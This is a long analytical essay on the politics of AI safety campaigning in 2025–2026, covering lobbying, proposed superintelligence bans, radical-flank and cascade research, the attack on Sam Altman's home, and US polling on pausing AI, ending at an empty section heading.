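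The choice between lobbying lawmakers and campaigning to the public depends partly on who else is talking to the government. British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. In Brussels, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and a count of meetings does not measure influence. But critics of the companies cannot use votes to make up for any lack of access to officials if voters have not heard their case.

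Leicht replies that AI safety is not a handful of poor charities fighting the tobacco industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that the people they trained found work in laboratories, think tanks and the federal government.

This access produced little legislation in Washington. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised prompt action, according to Vox's *The AI rules that US policymakers are considering, explained*. In July the White House obtained voluntary promises from the companies, and a bipartisan House task force reported in 2024. In *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, the Republican senator Mike Rounds told Everett (2025) in December 2025 that states were acting because Congress was slow. In 2026 the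 Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated a comprehensive bill, the kind of work Leicht recommends. According to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), leaders of both parties responded to the bill and the task force with a shrug.

Even cheap measures with few opponents have stalled. Specialists have long wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned the idea, but nobody had made it compulsory by mid-2026.

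Leicht's best counterexample is the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, which set up voluntary testing of frontier models and early access for the government. Leicht attributes the order to alarm among officials. Banks frightened by the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, contacted the Treasury, which got its secretary, Scott Bessent, involved. Lobbyists and officials can evidently get something done without a mass campaign. However, frightened officials can be as imprecise as frightened voters. Leicht himself complains that the resulting system fits hacking but makes little sense for biological weapons, since giving defenders early access to a model does not produce vaccines.

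### After September 2026

Leicht had softened towards a slowdown before the September uproar. In a March essay he had called a pause "bad policy and worse politics", and in the August interview he still thought no government would choose to crash the stock market by stopping development indefinitely. But he could imagine a good version of a modest, coordinated slowdown, in which companies moved some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Leicht and Singer (2026) published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, which is based on the premise that most institutions cannot keep up with AI.

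He has changed his emphasis on slowing down, but he hasn't withdrawn his warning about public attention. One of his August forecasts now looks wrong, however. He doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because a disaster clear enough to shake people would probably come too late. Within weeks, Coxon's resignation had led senators to discuss extinction without any deadly disaster.

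ControlAI came to demand more. Alfour has not publicly softened the argument, and Miotti, the group's founder, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That claim is too strong, because an international ban would take years to negotiate and a slowdown could provide some of that time. Miotti added that ControlAI had shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties.

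ControlAI also wrote the bill to prohibit superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Coxon resigned the same day, so the drafting must have come before the surge of public interest. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as a system able to damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. This definition does not settle in advance which training runs to stop, which is the sort of difficulty Leicht expects in a ban with a simple slogan. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. A week after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government answered that a ban was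 not the right approach.

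## Whether radical demands make a proposal more acceptable

Miotti thinks campaigners should demand a ban because a slowdown would not be enough, while Leicht fears that such demands make narrower rules politically harder to pass. They disagree partly about a factual question, which is whether hearing an extreme position in public makes other people feel freer to state a milder one or puts them off the whole subject. Social scientists have studied both reactions on issues such as immigration, animal rights and climate change, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on a demand to pause AI.

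The nearest evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But Soares co-wrote the book, and the audience had chosen to come. The survey also measured only beliefs, and did not ask whether people now found the subject easier to raise with friends or colleagues.

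### Views that people were hiding

People who think their opinion is unpopular often keep it to themselves. If many of them do this, each one hears little agreement and feels almost alone. When something then reveals how many others agree, they may all start speaking up within weeks, even though nobody has changed their mind.

*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested this on 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Donald Trump won the metropolitan area in 2016 but Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had. They then offered each participant an extra dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to them, to a strongly anti-immigration group. They promised half the participants anonymity and hinted to the rest that other local participants would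 see their names.

Among people who had read about Clinton's victory, 30 per cent donated when they could do so anonymously, but only 20 per cent donated when they expected others to see. Among those who had read about Trump's victory, the figures were 31 and 33 per cent. The two groups donated at almost the same rate in private, but only the Clinton group was more reluctant to donate in public. The Trump group also guessed that 50 per cent of Pittsburgh voters held anti-immigrant views, while the Clinton group guessed 43 per cent. This experiment alone cannot show whether Trump's victory reduced the stigma or Clinton's increased it, though an earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests that Trump's victory reduced it.

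In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and one of the donors. They gave significantly more to a donor who had acted publicly in an area Trump had won. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that such a donor might only have been going along with the neighbours. Once a view seems common, even its opponents punish people less for expressing it.

This describes the AI industry rather well. An employee who privately wanted a slowdown in early 2026 could not know how many colleagues agreed until the employees' July statement gave some idea. Voters had more information, because polls had shown support for a pause since 2023, but they may not have taken in the results. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans vastly underestimated how many others tried to limit climate change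 or thought people should, and that correcting this mistake made them more willing to act.

In both cases, people responded to learning what many others thought or did. A lone campaigner shows only that one more person holds the view, and may confirm the impression that only eccentrics hold it.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

An extreme group might also help by making other groups in its movement look reasonable. The popular version of Overton's idea relies on this effect. Sociologists call the part of a movement with the most extreme demands or tactics its radical flank.

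*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that separated demands from tactics. In the second, participants read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a different, moderate group and rated their support for it.

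| Tactics of the first group | Support for the moderate group when the first group's demand was moderate | Support when it was radical |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Property damage and stone-throwing | 73.5 | 72.8 |

In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group by about four points, but the radical demand had no statistically significant effect on any measure. The first experiment, on animal rights, gave similar results, except that a radical demand made participants identify a little more with the moderate group. Radical tactics did not change what people thought about the wider cause in either experiment, so they did not make climate policy more popular.

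This is a problem for campaigners who hope that demanding a full pause will win support for a slowdown. PauseAI combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics, a combination that barely increased support for the moderates in these experiments. But the experiments took only minutes, and Elmore's argument is about a demand that people hear for years. Simpson and colleagues also warn that reading about two groups in quick succession probably exaggerates the contrast between them.

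There is less evidence from real protests. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas licences, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. In a study published in 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. But the whole country could follow the protest in the news, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and something else may have drawn the same people to both organisations. Simpson co-wrote the study, so it is not entirely independent support for the earlier result. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues reported mixed results from two more experiments, which used fake newspaper articles about protests.

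*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined the group's whole three-year campaign and concluded that it had no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or oil licences, in either direction. In a small survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Many thought it wanted to stop all use of fossil fuels at once. The protests helped make licences a political issue, since newspapers tended to write more about licences when the group was in the news. But Conservative ministers also used Just Stop Oil to justify issuing new licences, and politicians cited it when they gave the police and courts more power over protesters.

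Just Stop Oil's demand was moderate enough for the Labour Party to propose something similar. Its tactics made the group famous but hid that demand from most people. The same problem would hurt campaigners for an AI pause even more, because they need the public to understand which part of AI development would stop.

### Copying and repetition

A third mechanism is repetition, which can spread a claim without hidden agreement or a contrast between groups. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this habit combines with social pressure. Repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Some come to believe it from hearing it, while others go along to win approval or to avoid having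 to explain their doubts at length.

The copying can be rational, as a simple game shows. Players draw from one of two urns without knowing which. One urn contains two red balls for every blue one, and the other contains two blue for every red. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it privately, puts it back and announces a guess about which urn it came from.

Suppose Ann draws red and guesses the red urn. Ben also draws red and guesses the same. Cara draws blue, but she can infer that Ann and Ben both drew red, so the evidence favors red two to one and she should guess red too. Dev knows that Cara would have guessed red whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess and faces the same choice she did. Everyone after him also guesses red, so a hundred people may agree based on only two draws.

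The players will usually settle on the correct urn. The chance that the first two draws both point to it is 4/9, and the chance that both mislead is 1/9. If the two draws disagree, the evidence is balanced and the game in effect starts again, provided that players trust their own ball when the evidence is even. The eventual consensus is therefore correct with probability (4/9) ÷ (5/9), or four times in five, compared with two times in three for a player who relied on one ball. However, the hundredth player's choice adds no information, and players cannot tell a false consensus from a true one.

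Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) paid volunteers to play a game of this kind and found that such cascades usually formed when the early draws allowed it. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, found that cascades in longer games repeatedly collapsed and re-formed, and that they switched from the wrong urn to the right one more often than the reverse.

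Estimates of p(doom) are easy to misread in this way. Someone who hears similar numbers from Hinton, Musk and Hubinger may count them as three independent pieces of evidence, although people in the field read one another's arguments and know one another's estimates. The claim that nobody can stop AI may spread by the same copying. Players in the urn game gradually discover a mistake as they see new draws, but nobody can test a forecast of extinction that way. Incidents like those of summer 2026 still provide some new evidence.

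Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Frightening press reports about the neighbourhood began in the late 1970s, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, led a campaign that reached national television. Officials who doubted the danger kept quiet or risked accusations of a cover-up. The authorities moved more than 900 families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

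Even this example is not settled, because in 2011 researchers at New York's health department reported more premature births than expected among babies born at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also admit that they chose vivid cases to exploit their readers' reliance on the heuristic. A critic who calls alarm about AI a cascade may be right about how it spread, but would still need separate evidence that the alarm is false.

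### Insiders and experts

An endorsement from a respected insider can persuade people and also shield them from ridicule when they express the same view. A senator who publicly worries about human extinction may be ridiculed, but quoting Geoffrey Hinton can shift some of that ridicule to Hinton.

Experiments have mostly tested persuasion. In 2018 the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave Americans corrections of false claims about climate science and varied who made the corrections. Those from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest, were the most persuasive. This may help explain why Coxon, who gave up shares to leave Anthropic, seemed more credible to many people than executives who warned of danger while preparing to sell shares.

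Expert agreement seems to have a weaker effect. In an experiment published in 2024, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants in 27 countries that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This substantially corrected participants' beliefs about how many scientists agree, but only slightly increased their own belief in climate change and their worry about it. Campaigners for an AI pause cannot honestly make an equivalent claim, because prominent AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction and even more about pausing.

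None of this directly tests whether one person's endorsement makes it safer for the next person to speak. Broockman and Butler's letters come closer, since constituents did not think worse of a legislator for stating a position they disagreed with. Some people may therefore overestimate the risk of speaking first. In September 2026 Coxon, Hubinger and the chief executives spoke out in quick succession, possibly because each made it easier for the next. But they had all seen the same security incidents that summer, and several might have spoken even if the others had not.

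### When people recoil

Radical tactics can reduce support for the movements that use them. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including those for animal rights, against abortion and against Trump. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after reading about protests that harmed others or caused severe disruption. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, because the actions that attract the most attention also drive away supporters.

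Feinberg and Willer also co-wrote the study in which radical tactics helped moderates. The two results are compatible because the extreme group loses support while a separate, peaceful group gains some. That requires the public to tell the groups apart, and opponents have an incentive to blur the distinction. In Britain, the Conservative energy secretary called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

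Radical demands can also reduce support for the group that makes them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. But that demand would have required most participants to change what they ate, whereas pausing the training of new AI models would require much less of them. Pause campaigners might therefore lose less support, but the result gives them no reason to expect a gain.

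### The accusation that talk of doom encourages violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis. The FBI said the defendant was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and listed the names and addresses of company heads and investors, according to *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* (Duffy, 2026).

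The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack. The group said he had no role in the organisation and had never explicitly called for violence on the server, though one message was ambiguous, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Stop AI, a separate group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

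Critics blamed the ideas as well as the man. *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an article in the newsletter Dossier that was hostile to the movement, argued that people who expect extinction and judge actions by their consequences have no consistent reason to stop at petitions once petitions fail. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

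Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, answered that violence is immoral even when it works, and that nothing hurts the cause more. The second point answers the Dossier argument even for someone who cares only about consequences. Killing one executive would leave the companies, their chips and their competitors in place, and would make the public less willing to listen. But a frightened or unwell person may not follow the reasoning that far. One person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that others can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

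PauseAI's leaders go further and say that a peaceful movement reduces the danger. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes the group's aim as channelling people's concern into open and respectful advocacy. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy that much darker movements could otherwise emerge. The suspect had known about the peaceful route for two years, which is some evidence against this claim. But the claim may still be true, because nobody can count the people PauseAI has steered away from violence.

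Campaigns about local harms can evidently attract violent people, as can warnings of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody reportedly fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". Experts consulted for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) thought the companies' own language may also contribute, because describing AI as inevitable and disruptive could make people desperate.

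*Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (Axios, 2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence as of April. By July, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a surge of threats and violent rhetoric, and San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. No one seems to have measured how much of this came from fear of extinction, anger about jobs or imitation of the first attack.

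The effect on the movement's standing is equally uncertain. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that the movement as a whole was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. Yet *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced the two organisations together as "anti-AI groups facing questions", an association that could cancel any benefit to moderates. Five months later chief executives and candidates for office were openly discussing a slowdown or a pause. The attack had not made the subject taboo, but there is no sign that it helped.

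## Whether opinion changed or only attention

Resignations and attacks put AI in the news without showing that anyone changed their mind about it. Americans may have started to favor slowing AI down since 2023, or they may have favored it all along and only recently begun to care. Elmore and the Berkeley experts who doubted her agreed that a pause already polled well in 2023, so the polls from that spring are the baseline.

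### The six-month pause in 2023

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they were for or against "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The pollsters first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine per cent supported a pause, 13 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were not sure.

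That introduction gives only one side, so YouGov tested it the following week by showing each of 1,000 citizens one of three versions at random.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 57% | 22% |
| Original introduction | 61% | 19% |
| Original introduction plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

The introduction made little difference, and with about 330 people per version, gaps this small could be due to chance. But the original wording drew 61 per cent support in the second poll, eight points less than a few days earlier. The second poll left out non-citizens and asked about the pause after several questions on human extinction, and the letter was no longer fresh news. Any of these could explain the drop.

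Later that month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group whose subjects include AI risk, found 51 per cent in favour of a pause and 25 per cent against. Its question mentioned technology leaders who disagreed with the letter, and 20 per cent of respondents were neutral. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists polls in which support ranged from 49 per cent, for a "legally enforced pause", to 80 per cent, in a YouGov poll. The lowest figure came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution and so had no reason to favour a low result. AI Impacts concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

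A short pause therefore had far more supporters than opponents at a time when most politicians thought it impossible. The support was probably shallow, since many respondents had only just heard of the idea. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may record "pseudo-opinions" that people form on the spot when asked.

No pollster seems to have repeated the six-month question in 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct measure of whether support has grown. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That question is closer to the ban than to the pause, and a voter could oppose superintelligence while wanting today's training runs to continue.

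### Whether AI is moving too fast

Recent polls more often ask about pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. The centre interviewed them between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent too slow.

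The closest match from 2023 is a poll by Public First, which also offered a middle option. In AI Impacts' list, 33 per cent of its respondents wanted to slow AI down, 39 per cent wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11 per cent wanted to accelerate. The share who said AI was moving "too quickly" in the later poll is 31 points higher than the share who wanted to slow it down in 2023, or nearly double. People can think AI is moving too quickly without wanting to slow it down, so the two questions are not equivalent, but the gap is large enough that some of it may reflect a change in opinion.

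In another pair of polls, support for slowing AI was lower in the later one. In August 2023, 72 per cent of people polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred slowing AI down to developing it more quickly. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group that wants stricter rules, cites both polls in a memo. Neither pair is good evidence of a trend, because the two polls in each pair asked different questions. Campaign groups also choose which polls to commission and which to quote.

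The evidence is better for the months around September 2026. In polls for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 per cent thought AI development was too fast, and in July that 63 per cent did, almost the same as the 64 per cent in late September. Views on regulation show the same pattern. In June and July, 68 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough. These comparisons also use different pollsters, but a large shift in opinion would probably have shown up anyway. The public's views on pace and regulation barely changed after Coxon's post.

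### Fear of extinction

YouGov has asked people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. It has repeated the question often enough to show a trend. The figures below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned. They come from YouGov's two April 2023 polls, a report by the trade site MarketingProfs on a late 2024 poll, and later results from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

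| Date of poll | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Public concern about the danger rose after late 2024, but only to about its 2023 level. The dip in between coincides with the quieter period, and Gallup (2026) found a similar dip with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Neither series has a reading from after Coxon's resignation.

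The ABC poll, conducted from 9 to 13 October, used a different question about extinction. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which The Pulse of NH reprinted in full, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. That is lower than YouGov's 45 per cent, but it does not mean that fear fell over the summer, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely.

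Other wordings give much lower numbers. When YouGov (2026) asked in June whether AI was a threat to humanity's existence, 22 per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16 per cent picked AI, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that nearly half of Americans fear extinction from AI, even though a critic could point out that five in six did not pick it as a likely cause.

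The Seismic Foundation reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent between two surveys. Unless both surveys put the same question to similar samples, this is not good evidence that people became less worried, because a change of format alone can separate two results by almost 30 points. Concern never fell by more than ten points on either YouGov's question about extinction or Gallup's question about harm. In spring 2026, when YouGov asked about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, 57 per cent of respondents were very concerned and another 23 per cent were somewhat concerned. A real drop as large as the one Seismic reports would give a strong argument to campaigners who blame extinction warnings for the lack of a mass movement.

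Respondents to ABC's October poll had to choose between good and bad, and 57 per cent called AI bad for society. In April, YouGov let people answer "neither" or "not sure" about AI's effects on society, and 46 per cent expected them to be negative and 31 per cent positive. Among those who chose positive or negative, 60 per cent were negative, so ABC's figure is not evidence that opinion has worsened since April. YouGov's negative share rose earlier, from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and has hardly changed since.

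Opinion did change on jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent eleven months earlier. The increase is more consistent with the advice to campaign on harms people already feel than with the idea that extinction warnings were persuading people.

### Data centres

Americans are more united against data centres than on almost any other AI question. In the ABC poll, 66 per cent opposed building new ones in the United States and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. Opposition was somewhat higher in rural areas (78 per cent) than in cities (69 per cent). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports its writers' own August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in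 their communities.

The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. That is a larger share than in Heatmap's poll, where very few people mentioned anything like losing control of AI, but such distrust covers much more than a fear of superintelligence. The answers support Masley's doubt that people who oppose data centres also want limits on frontier models.

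It is harder to say when opinion changed. According to the survey report, opposition grew during 2026. The rise from 65 per cent in August to 72 per cent in October is consistent with that, though the two figures come from different pollsters. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the previous year. This suggests that opinion changed mostly between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. It is also possible that many people formed their first opinion about data centres when a developer proposed one nearby, rather than changing an existing one.

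### Party and age

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties on a pause. By autumn 2026 the parties clearly differed on related questions. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and in the ABC poll 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

Some of the partisan gap predates September, when Trump called the warnings a hoax. An earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The format of the question can also reverse the gap. When YouGov asked people to choose likely causes of extinction from a list, 18 per cent of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats, many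 of whom had used one of their three choices on climate change.

Republican voters still want much more restraint on AI than their leaders do. Small majorities think AI is moving too fast and that the federal government regulates it too little, and 58 per cent oppose a data centre in their community. But among the "MAGA Republicans" closest to Trump, 53 per cent support building more data centres nationally and 80 per cent approve of how Trump is handling AI.

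In April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Yet Rethink Priorities found that the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Older people evidently had other reasons for wanting one, perhaps a general wariness of new technology, so support for a pause may not be a good measure of fear.

Young people have since become much more negative about AI. The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. The national figure hardly changed, so older adults must have become slightly less negative.

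### How much voters care

None of this shows that AI matters to people when they vote. In April 2023, 46 per cent of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about extinction, but 72 per cent told Rethink Priorities that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. When Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1 per cent named AI, according to AI Impacts.

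In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Twenty-nine per cent gave an economic issue, 9 per cent government ethics and reform, and 7 per cent immigration. AI did not reach the 4 per cent needed to appear in the published list, and neither did abortion or guns. Elmore's claim that AI now outranks both could therefore be true even though few voters bring up any of the three.

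In spring 2026, Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent chose AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Staff could be wrong about voters, but their answers match what campaigners said they had heard from members of Congress.

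Two polls seemed to contradict each other after the midterms. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the founder of the Republican firm Cygnal said its poll found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. AI and data centres are not quite the same subject, but most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked their questions.

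A voter who can barely pay for groceries might also dislike a data centre planned outside town. If an interviewer asks an open question about what matters most, the voter says "prices" and isn't counted as concerned about data centres. If the interviewer instead reads out eight issues and asks whether each was a major factor, the same voter says yes to prices, health care, corruption and data centres. The voter's opinions are the same in both interviews, but the list includes a subject they would not have brought up and lets them choose it without giving up prices.

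In an April 2023 YouGov poll, people reported more concern about human extinction when reminded of a possible cause. YouGov first asked how concerned they were about the human race ending for any reason, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. It then named nuclear weapons as a possible cause, and 66 per cent were concerned about that alone, even though the first question already covered it.

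People who must pick one issue from a list are reminded of every issue on it but still have to choose between them. When exit pollsters asked voters to pick their most important issue in this way, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). On the question about major factors, roughly nine in ten voters said government corruption was one, and about as many said the cost of living was. Over half said the same of data centres, a substantial share but well below the other two.

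Voters' priorities therefore seem to have changed much less than the public positions of chief executives and senators. The exception is data centres, which enough people cared about to sway local ballots and to become a campaign theme. Voters may also be open to persuasion about which party to trust. In Daniller and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of the twelve policy areas covered. Few of Cygnal's respondents had voted on AI, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

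## How much podcasts and commentators contributed

Voters' views on AI barely changed in September 2026, so podcasts and commentators probably did not cause that month's upheaval by persuading large numbers of people. They may still have supplied arguments, recruited campaigners or changed the minds of a few influential people. Donors who fund such shows have mostly measured how many people the shows reach, which is easier to measure than any of these effects.

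### What a dollar buys

Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a way to compare channels in 2025, working with Austin Chen of Manifund, a site that funds such videos. The formula multiplies the time people spend watching by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the value of the audience. An average person counts as 1, most audiences score between 1 and 10, and an audience of only the US president might score a billion. *Qf* reflects how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, with the average Rob Miles video set at 1. *Qm* measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches the one the donor wants. A donor who mainly wants viewers to work in AI safety might score a video about pausing AI at 0.5. The total is then divided by the channel's costs, including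 the market value of unpaid work.

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar would buy about eight unadjusted minutes of YouTube advertising, or ten unadjusted minutes of a person's time at the average world income. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 unadjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because several people said the videos had helped lead them into AI safety careers. That raises the score to about 380 for a donor who fully agrees with Miles's message. The videos beat advertising even without this weight, but most of their lead comes from it.

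One of the ranked creators, who makes podcasts and TikTok clips, found errors in the data. The ranking credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel, and the podcast had closer to 1 million. For creators who had sent no data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched a third of each video, but viewers of this creator's most popular podcasts watched about 12 per cent. Some podcasts had also bought views through advertising. Correcting the data raised the creator's own score from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. The ranking also left out audio-only listening, although Nathan Labenz said he got more engagement from audio-only listeners to *The Cognitive Revolution*.

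Even accurate figures for a channel's past videos may be a poor guide to how its next one will do. The *AI in Context* film about the AI 2027 scenario cost 80,000 Hours about $160,000, including staff time. Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. The same team's film about MechaHitler cost slightly more and got 419,000 hours, though it had been out for three months less. The first film got about 525 unweighted minutes of viewing per dollar and the second about 145. The team did not know whether either film had changed anyone's behaviour. It guessed that an hour of video was worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

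### A year of episodes and one post

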